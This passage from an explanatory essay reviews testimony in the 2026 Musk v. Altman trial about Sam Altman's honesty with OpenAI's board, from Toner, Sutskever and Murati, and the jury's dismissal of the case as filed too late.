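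In court in May 2026, Altman said there had been "misunderstandings" and that he "was not trying to deceive the board". He called the firing an "incredible betrayal", and Quartz (2026) reported his complaint that the directors had offered little justification beyond saying he had been less than forthcoming. This is a fair criticism of how they fired him, but it does not explain the three approvals or why several senior colleagues had separately reached similar conclusions about him.

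### What the trial added

In *Musk v. Altman*, people who had mostly spoken anonymously or through reporters testified under oath. Toner said that no single incident had caused the firing and described "a pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. Sutskever confirmed that he had written the memo accusing Altman of lying and of setting executives against one another, and said he had been worried about Altman's leadership for about a year.

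Sutskever's evidence deserves particular weight. He runs a rival AI company, but he estimated his stake in OpenAI at about $7 billion, so testimony that damaged OpenAI could have cost him a lot of money. He also helped OpenAI's defense by saying that nobody had promised to keep it a nonprofit.

In recorded testimony, Murati said her concern was about Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Futurism reports that she also testified that he had wrongly told her a new model could skip a safety review. She had worked to bring him back in 2023, so it is hard to dismiss her as someone who had always wanted him gone. Her testimony fits Hagey's account, in which she thought Altman had managed people badly but feared that the board's way of removing him would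 wreck the company.

The verdict did not resolve any of this. On 18 May 2026, a nine-member advisory jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, and the judge agreed and dismissed the case. The jurors did not rule on the merits of his complaint (Fortune, 2026). Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reported their conclusion that he had known about the conduct more than three years before he filed the suit. His lawyers promised to appeal. Even a verdict on the merits would have decided only whether Altman and Brockman had betrayed a charity's purpose and profited from it. Altman's candour with his directors in 2023 was evidence about his credibility, but the jury was never asked to rule on it.
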